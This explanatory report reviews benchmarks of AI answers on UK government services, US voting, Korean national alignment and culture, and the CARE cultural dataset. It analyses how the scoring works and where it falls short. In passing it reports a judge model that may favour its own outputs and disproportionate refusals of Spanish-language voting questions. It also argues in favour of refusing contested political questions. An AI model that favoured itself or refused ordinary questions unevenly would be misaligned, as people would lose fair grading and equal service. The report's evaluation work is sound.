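A reply about a benefit can give the right amount but the wrong deadline, so a single verdict on the whole reply loses information. In FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, a person or a language model splits the reply into single claims, checks each one against a trusted text such as a Wikipedia article, and computes the share that the text supports.

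Majithia and colleagues changed the trusted text to the reference answer. They compare claims with it rather than with the GOV.UK page because a page often sets out rules for many people, and the judge would have to work out which ones apply to the person asking. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, both splits the answers into claims and checks them.

Precision alone, the share of claims that are supported, would give 100% to a reply consisting of one true sentence. The team therefore also measures recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 100%. The final score combines precision and recall with the same F1 formula as BERTScore.

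In an invented example, a woman asks about a grant for her first baby. The reference answer contains five facts: the grant is a single payment, it is £500, it is for people on certain benefits, she need not repay it, and she must claim within six months of the birth. The model makes eight claims. Four match the reference, one gives a deadline of three months, and three, such as which form to use, are true but missing from the reference. The table shows the score for this answer and for two improved versions.

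| Version of the answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 8 | 4 | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Without the three extra facts | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| With the correct deadline | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 100% | 77% |

Deleting three true statements raises the score more than correcting the deadline does, although only the wrong deadline could mislead the woman. Majithia and colleagues penalise extra material deliberately because a long reply can make it hard to find what the asker needs. Their concern is fair, but the score penalises a useful addition in the same way as a false one.

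The judge seems to have been more lenient than the formula suggests. At least half of the replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92% or more, which is possible only if the judge accepted at least 86% of their claims. But Claude's replies contained on average nearly 17 more claims than the reference answers. If a reference answer had 10 facts, those 10 would have to support about 23 of the 27 claims in a reply. Some of Claude's replies repeated themselves, which accounts for part of this. The judge may have accepted the other claims even though the reference answer doesn't contain them, and a judge that does this will also accept some false claims. The team reports that people mostly agreed with the judge's decisions but doesn't publish a figure.

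### Results by model

The scores below are in percent. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond those in the reference answer, and "unanswered" is the share of replies that a small classifier labelled as not answering the question. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the models first received three sample questions with answers.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims | Unanswered | Mean score, with samples | Extra claims, with samples |
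|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 87.3 | 92.3 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 0.4 | 86.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.7 | 92.3 | 21.7 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 84.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 84.2 | 92.3 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 79.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 82.9 | 92.3 | 24.5 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 81.5 | 89.7 | 22.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 80.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 81.0 | 95.6 | 32.9 | 14.2 | 0.2 | 82.0 | 12.5 |
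| o3 (2025) | 81.0 | 96.0 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 0.2 | 78.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 79.7 | 93.3 | 30.9 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 78.7 | 93.8 | 31.9 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 80.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78.6 | 92.7 | 32.0 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 79.7 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 74.5 | 85.7 | 26.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 79.9 | 7.5 |

There is some reason to doubt the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the test and one of the oldest, comes third, ahead of GPT-5.2. It also judged the answers, and the team warns that it may favour its own. Another Llama model comes second. The team tested GPT-5.2, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on only 500 questions each, so chance could move their mean scores by about 3 points in either direction, which is more than the gap between the best and the worst of them in the first run.

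The large standard deviations are more informative for someone who might rely on these models. GPT-5.2 has a higher median than Claude Haiku 4.5 but a lower mean, because more of its replies scored very low. A model that scored zero on 15% of questions and 95% on the rest would have about the same mean and spread as GPT-5.2. All five OpenAI models show this pattern, whatever their age, so it may partly reflect how the test handled their output as well as what they know. The team put each question to a model once per run, so the figures don't show whether someone who asked the same question twice would get the same answer.

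Majithia and colleagues labelled every question with one of 16 topics and 139 narrower subjects, and one of their aims was to find areas that models handle badly. But they published no scores by topic, so readers can't tell from the paper whether models do worse on, say, immigration or housing.

The Open Data Institute, the British organisation where the work took place, published some of the wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly gave a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Guardian's Allowance is a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died, but GPT-OSS-20B gave the condition as being the guardian of a child who has died. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. This last error resembles those in Feng's Medicaid test, where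 models gave one US state's rule for another.

### Answering everything, and answering briefly

The models tried to answer almost every question, leaving at most 1.6% unanswered in either run. The classifier wrongly marks about one valid answer in 150 as unanswered, so in the first run only Kimi K2's rate was clearly higher than this error would produce. A reply that answers the question but adds a warning or suggests an expert counts as an answer.

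Majithia and colleagues see this as a reason for distrust, and the Open Data Institute argues that no advice is better than bad advice on such matters. But the benchmark is a poor test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, because Qwen wrote every question from a page that contains the answer, so a well-informed model should never refuse. To test this, the team would need to include questions that GOV.UK doesn't answer, or compare the models' stated confidence with their errors.

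The Open Data Institute's experiment only weakly supports its finding that forcing models to be more concise lowered their accuracy. To get shorter replies, the team showed the models three sample answers of a few sentences each rather than setting a length limit. Six of the eleven models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The drop was about 1 point or less for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and more than 4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Four other models made slightly more claims and scored higher, while o3 made more claims and scored lower.

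The Open Data Institute's explanation is that a model with less room doesn't prioritize official information. That is possible, but the experiment didn't trace where the models' claims came from. A shorter reply also has fewer chances to match the facts in the reference answer, and it loses the repeated claims that may have raised the precision of longer replies. The samples could have affected the content too, since they were all about particular subjects such as council tax and childcare.

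### What machine-written questions leave out

Qwen writes each question from a page, so the question fits that page. Its instructions were also to ask only about definite information and to avoid words like "might" and "possibly". Real problems are often less tidy. A person may need rules from two pages, leave out the detail that decides the case or misunderstand what a benefit is for. In the Open Data Institute's example of a missing detail, Qwen3 32B told a small charity to follow the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, although the deadline depends on it.

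The scoring method also relies on the reference answers more than their quality check justifies. It treats each one as a perfect account of the GOV.UK guidance for the person asking. If Qwen's reference answer misstates the page, a model that gives the correct rule loses marks.

The same happens when the rule changes. Majithia and colleagues note that the reference answers start to go out of date almost as soon as they are released, and they plan regular updates. Until the next update, a model that has learned last month's new rate scores lower than one that still gives the old rate. Outdated answers are therefore hard to study with a fixed answer key. The Norwegian legal benchmark could separate them from other errors only because it had a dated history of each rule.

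### GOV.UK Chat: answers from official guidance only

A system that looks up the current page each time avoids part of this problem. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, built the first prototype of such a system, GOV.UK Chat, in July 2023. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it handles a question:

1. Before writing an answer, the system blocks inappropriate questions. A language model sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for personal advice and questions that published guidance can answer.
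2. Software searches GOV.UK by meaning, using an encoder from Amazon. The team has already divided each page into sections that keep their headings, and it ranks some types of document higher so that current and authoritative guidance comes first.
3. A language model writes an answer from the sections it receives and cites them. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
4. A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

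Recent versions use Anthropic's Claude models, though the team doesn't say which Claude version. The retrieval is far more elaborate than the word matching in the Kazakh experiment.

The team grades answers on six criteria, including whether the answer follows the retrieved text, whether each fact agrees with GOV.UK and whether necessary detail is missing. The team uses model judges and other automatic measures to test each change quickly. Subject experts and content designers from several departments also read logs of real conversations, and automatic monitoring flags doubtful answers for people to review.

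The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest. It attributes the rise to the service's data scientists and better underlying models, but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also doesn't say whether the two measurements used the same questions, so the 14-point rise is only a rough guide to the improvement.

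An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The remaining errors are often omissions, where the chatbot answers only part of a question. For example, a parent might ask whether she qualifies for free childcare and how to apply, but be told only how to apply. This is less dangerous than an invented rule, but she might apply for childcare she doesn't qualify for.

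The chatbot is also designed to give a partial answer or none rather than a misleading one, a behaviour that Majithia and colleagues found lacking in general-purpose models. In the latest figures, it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of all in-scope questions received an accurate answer.

The two public pilots show how real questions differ from Qwen's questions. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Some were so ambiguous that the chatbot gave no answer, and the team taught it to ask for clarification. Other people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, and published guidance cannot replace that.

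The chatbot's 90% can't be compared directly with Claude Haiku 4.5's 87.3% in CitizenQuery-UK, because the two tests are scored differently. The benchmark gives partial credit for each claim, whereas the Government Digital Service passes or fails the whole answer. If every answer from a system gave nine of the ten facts needed and nothing else, the system would score about 95% on the benchmark, but a strict assessor who considered the tenth fact necessary would put its accuracy at 0%. The tests also use different questions and different judges, since the service uses human experts alongside its automatic tools.

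The Government Digital Service also says that its chatbot does better than widely used assistants on government questions, but it published no figures for those assistants. A fair comparison would put the same recent questions to both and have the same experts grade the answers. In May 2026 the service was starting to open the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app.

### Voting in the United States

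Voting is a harder subject for a general-purpose assistant because the rules differ by state, the dates change with every election, and a correct answer is useless if it comes too late. Demand also appears to rise quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one recent week were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to the company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

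*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test from the firm Dewey Digital. The testers copied popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers on candidates, policies and voting rules.

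In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

About one in three of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The average for the other four products was about 7%, assuming every product supplied the same number of answers. Gardner concludes that the choice of product matters more than the choice of question.

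These results describe products at a particular time and depend on more than the underlying model. A company can add search or a feed of official data, as Anthropic was doing that month. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026), from 15 October, describes a plan to give Claude voting details for each state from the organisation Democracy Works. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces a partnership with the same organisation for ChatGPT. Gardner published the results on 26 October, so some of Claude's answers may predate the change.

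Search doesn't guarantee a current answer. The products in the test cited nearly 1.6 million sources between them and still gave outdated answers, probably because pages about earlier elections remain online and look much like the current ones. GOV.UK Chat can filter and rank documents from a single publisher, while a general-purpose assistant has to choose among state websites, local newspapers and old guides. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that their answers had improved but were still often incomplete or inconsistent. The answers directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

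Error rates also depend on whether graders count omissions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That is more than twice Gardner's figure, but Gardner counts only mistakes in what an answer states. An answer that gives the right registration deadline but omits the identity document a voter must bring would count as a failure only in the September study.

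Unanswered questions were much more common than in CitizenQuery-UK. From September, the testers also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of the questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no response, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Some of these failures may reflect deliberate caution, since Nix describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as only now starting to answer questions about the midterms. But caution about elections doesn't explain why questions in Spanish went unanswered more than twice as often. Only 15% of the official sources cited in answers to the Spanish questions were pages in Spanish, so a voter who followed a link to check a date would usually have to read it in English.

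## South Korea: a national opinion survey and school textbooks

The British researchers could take their answers from GOV.UK because benefits have official rules. Opinions have no official source, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed the South Korean public for the values questions in their test, *KorNAT*. They introduced the term "national alignment" for how well a model fits a particular country, and divided it into two parts. Social value alignment is how closely a model's answers match the views of the country's people. Common knowledge alignment is how much the model knows of what people there usually learn at school. KorNAT has 4,000 multiple-choice questions on values and 6,000 on knowledge.

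### From the news to a survey

The team developed the value questions from 1,644 keywords. Of these, 125 concerned social conflicts and came largely from monthly reports by the firm Hankook Research. The other 1,519 were frequent words in South Korean news between August 2022 and July 2023. For each keyword, the team gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, an average of eight news articles, one at a time, and had it draft short yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four graduates edited the drafts, and the seven most diligent then checked the questions again.

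Many of the questions concern issues that were in the news at the time. One asks whether the army should respond if North Korea launches another missile, and another asks whether a drunk driver's illness should shorten his sentence. A few are hardly about values. One mentions that the national pension fund lost 8.22% in 2022 and asks whether overly risky investment was to blame. That question has a factual answer, which most respondents could get wrong.

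In a December 2023 survey, 6,174 South Korean adults each answered about 152 questions on average, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To catch careless respondents, the team included questions with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" unless they knew every species of grasshopper, and repeated a question about university entrance exams in different wordings. The team discarded the answers of everyone who failed these checks, which left an average of 219 answers per question.

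### Correcting for who answered

The respondents were younger than the population, more often female and more often university-educated. Survey researchers usually correct for this by weighting, which makes answers from under-represented groups count for more. In the figures that Lee and colleagues used, people aged 60 and over make up 19.96% of the population but only 11.47% of respondents. Dividing 19.96 by 11.47 gives a weight of 1.74, so 100 answers from this group count as 174. An answer from a woman in her thirties has a weight of 0.55, so 100 of them count as 55. The 19.96% figure looks low for a country that is ageing so fast, and may leave out the oldest residents.

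The team calculated similar weights for education, region and income, and multiplied them all together. Only 58 respondents, or 0.94% of the sample, reported an income of at least 100 million won, compared with 17.8% in the population figures, so each of them counts 19.4 times. A typical question has about two such people among its 219 respondents, and before the other adjustments those two account for nearly a fifth of the result. The gap between the sample and the population figures is so wide that the survey may have recorded personal incomes and the population figures household incomes. The education weight for people who only attended elementary school also looks wrong. It is 22.74, but the shares printed in the same paper would give about 4.2.

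Lee and colleagues report that each measured share is within about 5.5 percentage points of the true one. Their appendix uses the 95% confidence level, meaning that about 95 in 100 such surveys would come that close. The margin is 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who chose an option and n is the number of answers. With 219 answers, the margin is 5.4 points for an option that 20% of people chose and 6.8 points for one that half chose.

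The formula also assumes a simple random sample in which every respondent counts equally. Unequal weights make the results less precise, as if fewer people had answered. By a standard approximation, the income weights alone reduce 219 answers to the equivalent of about 45, which widens the margin of error for an option chosen by 20% of respondents to about 12 percentage points.

This matters a lot when measuring what South Koreans think about one issue, but much less when comparing models, because random errors mostly cancel out over 4,000 questions. The full set of weights changed no model's score by more than 2 points.

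### Three ways to score an opinion

The basic score (SVA in the paper) is the share of the public that chose the same answer as the model. Suppose that 10% of people strongly disagree, 20% disagree, 15% are neutral, 35% agree and 20% strongly agree. A model that chooses "agree" scores 0.35. The merged score (A-SVA) leaves out how strongly people feel by adding the two agreeing options together, so the same answer scores 0.55.

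The neutral-adjusted score (N-SVA) equals the basic score if more than half of the public is on one side, as it is here. If neither side passes 50%, a model earns a full point for answering "neutral" and nothing for any other answer. The table compares this question with one on which the public is divided, with answers split 20, 25, 15, 25 and 15%.

| Model's answer | Majority agrees: basic | Merged | Neutral-adjusted | Divided public: basic | Merged | Neutral-adjusted |
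|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Agree | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

On the divided question, "neutral" earns full marks although only 15% of people chose it. The neutral-adjusted score therefore measures whether a model avoids taking sides in disputes rather than whether it shares anyone's view.

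The team tested seven models available in 2023, including HyperCLOVA X, which the South Korean company NAVER trained on a large amount of Korean text. Each model answered every question under five differently worded instructions, and the team averaged the results. The table also shows the scores for always answering "neutral" and for always choosing the best-scoring answer.

| Model | Basic | Merged | Neutral-adjusted | Refused |
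|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.290 | 0.435 | 0.315 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.300 | 13.9% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.286 | 0.407 | 0.321 | 12.0% |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 | 1.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.303 | 0.513 | 0.312 | 0% |
| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 | |
| Highest possible | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 | |

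Google's PaLM 2 came closest to public opinion on the basic and merged scores. HyperCLOVA X, the Korean model, was near the bottom on both and led only on the neutral-adjusted score. Lee and colleagues conclude that it tends to avoid topics on which opinion is divided. But it scored only 0.026 more than a program that always answers "neutral", so it may choose that option often, whether or not it can identify the issues that divide the country.

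Refusal rates depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. GPT-4 refused 557 of the 4,000 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 294 across the five wordings. Claude refused 480 on average, with a standard deviation of 387. On the knowledge questions, refusals were rare for every model.

In another experiment, the team asked the models how someone from South Korea would respond. GPT-4's merged score rose from 0.448 to 0.528, whereas asking about someone from the United States gave 0.455. GPT-4 could therefore reproduce South Korean opinion more accurately than its ordinary answers suggested. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 0.435 to 0.503 with the South Korean prompt, but it also rose to 0.486 with the American one, so most of the gain had little to do with South Korea. Either prompt may have made the model take a side. The results for HyperCLOVA X and Gemini Pro are almost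 identical down to the third decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

To check that the scores reflect people's values, the team showed 107 people answers from Llama 2 and PaLM 2 to 100 questions, along with the models' explanations. On 94 of the questions, more than half of the participants preferred PaLM 2's answer. But participants also judged the reasoning. In the published example, both answers support compulsory insurance for electric scooters and one just explains it more fully, so a preference between them can't come from a difference in values.

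### Whether a model should match the majority

Lee and colleagues hold that a model needs to reflect a country's values before the public there uses it. There is a reasonable case for this, because many models lean towards English-speaking cultures, and an unadjusted model would give South Koreans somebody else's values. A developer could bring a model closer to local views by training it on native speakers' judgments, but would still need a way to check the result.

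The basic and merged scores favor a model that always sides with the largest group. On the question where 35% of the public agree, a model that gave each answer as often as the public does, choosing "agree" 35% of the time, "disagree" 20% of the time and so on, would average 0.235. A model that always chose "agree" would score 0.35, although it would never give the answers chosen by the other 65%. On 29% of the questions, no side had a majority even after merging. Opinions also differed by age, most of all between people in their twenties and those over 60.

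Other researchers measure models against political neutrality, and a perfect score on KorNAT could count as bias by that standard. If most South Koreans favour a left-wing economic policy, for example, a model that agrees with them gains points on KorNAT but is less neutral by the other measure. *Polar* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on political issues. All of them leaned to the progressive left on American content, but their positions on South Korean content were more mixed and closer to the centre. Translation alone shifted the results. *Calculating Political Bias in Korean Language Models* (Song and Song, 2026) found that Korean models mostly leaned moderately left on economic questions and varied widely on social ones.

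KorNAT gives a model no credit for refusing to answer. But many people would think an assistant that talks to millions of voters is right to refuse when asked whether the army should respond to a missile launch.

The survey seems more useful as a test of whether a model can predict opinion than as a target for the model's own answers. Researchers could test this directly by asking the model to estimate the share of people choosing each option and comparing its estimates with the survey results. This would also give the model credit for knowing about minority opinions.

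Like the reference answers about British services, the survey results go out of date, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both parts of the benchmark need regular updates.

### Questions from school textbooks

The 6,000 knowledge questions cover seven subjects from South Korea's school-equivalency exam, which people can take instead of finishing school. The team recruited 21 graduates to write them from 39 textbooks and exam guides, without using a language model. Some questions need one fact and others need two, such as which king introduced a certain policy and what he did about Buddhism. The exam's pass mark is 60 out of 100, so the team set 0.6, or 60% correct, as the standard for a model. The results, in percent correct, were:

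| Model | Korean | Social studies | Korean history | Common sense | Maths | Science | English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 32.3 | 34.6 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31.1 | 36.7 | 26.9 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 30.5 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4 | 37.0 | 42.1 | 33.5 | 40.8 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 38.6 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 | 42.8 | 33.5 |
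| HyperCLOVA X | 78.3 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 31.6 | 66.6 | 86.9 | 70.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 65.2 | 77.7 | 53.1 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 83.4 | 66.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 62.5 | 75.2 | 49.1 | 70.7 | 45.0 | 64.8 | 79.8 | 63.9 |

Three models passed. HyperCLOVA X scored 0.761 in Korean history, 23 points more than PaLM 2, although the two scored almost the same in social studies and science. Since PaLM 2 could clearly handle the test, this is fairly good evidence that the Korean model had learned more Korean history. Its lead was 27 points on questions that need one fact but only 13 on those that need two.

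The low scores of the other four models are harder to interpret. In every published sample, one of the four options amounts to "I don't know", so a model that picks at random from the other three gets 33% right on average. Llama 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude did no better than this overall. GPT-4 got less than half of the English questions right, even though the answer to one sample is just another way to say "Can I use your computer?" Something about the format probably lowered its score. Some wrong options are true statements that don't answer the question, which may have misled models that had the relevant knowledge.

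### What the government approved

KorNAT passed a review by the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which checks the quality of datasets for the South Korean government. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as government-approved. The TTA examined the data against qualitative and quantitative criteria, which is more checking than most benchmarks get. The paper doesn't list the criteria, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers looked at the survey weights, for example.

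The TTA had some ties to the project, which received government funding. Lee and colleagues thank the TTA's Trustworthy AI Center for taking part in discussions about planning the benchmark. They also thank teams from NAVER, SK Telecom, LG and other companies that build Korean models. One of the paper's authors works at NAVER, whose model came first on the knowledge questions.

Approving a dataset does not mean approving the models that do well on it, and it does not make the majority's view on a disputed question correct, or even official. This matters because some questions are about the government's own policies. For example, the exam question that the survey repeated was about whether a decision by the Presidential Office would make education fairer. If ministries bought only models that scored well on such questions, developers would have a reason to train models to agree with whatever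 policy was popular when the survey took place.

So far the government has relied only partly on benchmarks in its own decisions. In August 2026 it was deciding which domestic models to keep supporting. Kim (2026) reports in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* that an international index counted for 25 points out of 100 and a state agency's own benchmark for 15. Experts and users awarded the other 60.

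### Whether locally built models know more

Local models may not generally have the advantage that HyperCLOVA X showed in Korean history. In *CulturalBench*, a test covering 45 countries and regions, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better on European culture than a model from the French company Mistral, and better on Chinese culture than one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

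CulturalBench has 1,696 questions based on things people had noticed in their own countries, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). Five people from the relevant place checked each question, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed on an answer. The harder version asks whether each of four options is true or false, and a model must get all four right. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60.4% and its o1 scored 61.5%, while people scored 92.4%. The human score is high partly because the team had already removed the questions on which people disagreed.

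Chiu and colleagues turned to this format because the ordinary multiple-choice version was too easy to answer using shortcuts. A program that was not given the question, and chose the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name, got 40.4% right. Models also averaged only 20.9% on questions with several correct options, compared with 49.6% on the rest. For example, a model may correctly select chopsticks as something Chinese people eat with but wrongly reject spoons.

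The finding about Mistral and DeepSeek is weak evidence about models like HyperCLOVA X. A company's location doesn't reliably indicate what its models were trained on, and Mistral and DeepSeek both build general-purpose models for customers around the world. GPT-4o may also have been the stronger model overall, which would help it on questions about any region. There appear to be no published CulturalBench scores for the leading models of 2026.

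Comparing a model before and after extra training on Korean text would be more informative. In a separate experiment with small models, Lee and colleagues tested five Korean versions of multilingual models alongside the originals. Only the Korean version of Llama 2 13B did much better than its original on the knowledge questions, scoring 32.4% against 22.3%. The other four gained less than a point or did slightly worse. Even 32.4% is no better than guessing among the three real answers, so the improvement may come more from reading Korean better than from knowing more about South Korea.

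There also appear to be no published KorNAT scores for models from 2025 or 2026, although *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (2024), a public ranking of Korean models, adopted both parts of the benchmark. The closest recent results come from CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture with 1,995 questions from official exams and teaching materials. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a CLIcK score of 90.7% for Solar Open 2, a model from the South Korean company Upstage. GPT-5.4 mini scored 89.6% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 89.2%. On HAE-RAE, another Korean test, Solar Open 2 scored 73.8%, DeepSeek 73.1% and GPT-5.4 mini 69.4%.

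Upstage ran these tests itself and compared its model only with small versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. KT, a South Korean telecoms company, likewise reports in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) that its model led on Korean society and culture, partly on tests it wrote itself. Even if Upstage's results are accurate, they show a very small advantage in factual knowledge. Upstage found a larger advantage in conversation. Raters compared replies in 835 turns of Korean conversation without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 26.6%. The lead was widest on matters such as which requests count as harmful by Korean norms.

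A test from November 2026 includes stronger foreign models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, started from questions in CLIcK and two collections of Korean professional and technical exams. They had GPT-5.5 write new questions that need the same knowledge but more thought. In some, the model must judge whether a rule covers a particular case, and in others it must decide which of several competing rules applies. These are the results, in percent correct, for the questions based on CLIcK:

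| Model | Built in | Does the rule apply? | Which rule applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 65.5 | 46.5 |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 72.4 | 40.6 |
| Solar Open | South Korea | 55.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | China | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | United States | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | United States | 96.6 | 94.1 |

The table exaggerates the gap, because Kim and colleagues deliberately started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had got wrong. Solar Open, the predecessor of Solar Open 2, scored 78.9% on the whole of CLIcK in Upstage's tests. The table also includes only 29 of the easier questions. Still, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain all of the 48-point difference between the best Korean and the best American model on the harder ones. The leading general-purpose models have probably overtaken the Korean ones at applying knowledge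 about South Korea, and may have caught up on the knowledge itself.

Korean models can also fail on things every schoolchild in South Korea learns. Kim reports that during public testing in 2026, a model from the company Motif garbled a line of the national anthem. When someone asked a test version of Solar Open 2 for the fourth verse, it made up lyrics.

Language models often need more than the relevant facts to answer a question about competing rules. Most models improved when Kim and colleagues supplied these facts with the harder questions from all three sources, but accuracy still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3% across all models except Aya Expanse, an older multilingual model. Adding statements about how the rules relate, such as which is the principle and which is the exception, raised accuracy by another 3 to 15 points. A Korean public service that adds retrieval to a model may therefore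 need to retrieve guidance on how the rules relate as well as the rules themselves.

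## China, the Arab world and Japan: answers ranked by native speakers

*CARE*, by a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sony, provides data for both training and testing models on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, whereas KorNAT only tests how well a model fits South Korea. It contains 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers, which native speakers rated from 1 to 10 for how well they suit the culture. The team kept 150 questions per culture for testing and used most of the rest for preference tuning.

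### Looking for questions about culture

The team started with Aya, a large instruction-tuning dataset by native speakers of many languages. Many of its items, such as a question about how many hearts an octopus has, have nothing to do with any particular place. The team removed these by hand, which left 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese items (27%), 600 of 3,264 Japanese items (18%) and 457 of 14,210 Arabic items (3%). A second Arabic dataset yielded another 162 items out of about 2,000. Native speakers had written nearly all of this material, so native authorship alone doesn't produce much local content.

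Four English-language collections on culture, including CulturalBench, added only 50 to 61 questions per culture. The team translated these by hand and replaced the answer options with written answers. It sorted all the questions into five categories:

| Category | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Things particular to a culture, such as a dish or a historical figure | 1,458 |
| Opinion | Views about such things, such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu | 538 |
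| Social norms | Behaviour towards others, such as whether to accept food with chopsticks in Japan | 457 |
| Commonsense | Everyday facts that locals take for granted, such as whether 40 yuan is a bad sum to put in a red envelope | 414 |
| Literacy | Language, proverbs and slang, such as what it means if someone's face "doesn't smile to hot bread" | 623 |

The existing datasets had very little on norms and commonsense, so the team asked native speakers who had lived abroad to search sites such as Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, for phrases like "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". The posts gave them ideas for 646 new questions, about three quarters of the total in these two categories. One question is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start.

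Collecting posts about culture shock abroad is a clever way to find customs that nobody at home would think to write down, but it only finds those that differ from customs in the country the traveller went to. A habit that Chinese and American people share, or one that differs between two Chinese provinces, is unlikely to come up.

### Nine answers, very few raters

Nine models answered each question, five large (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Large) and four small (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). The raters then ranked the answers from most to least culturally appropriate and gave each a score.

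The two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people who ranked the answers had also chosen and written the questions. The Chinese and Arab raters were university students, while the Japanese raters were graduates with jobs who had spent time abroad. Two students therefore represent the whole Arab world, although the saying about hot bread is specifically Lebanese.

To check the ratings, the team recruited nine more raters (four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese), who each scored the answers to 75 questions. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84 for the Chinese ratings, 0.86 for the Arab ones and 0.92 for the Japanese ones, far higher than the agreement on types of cultural content in *The Culture Funnel*.

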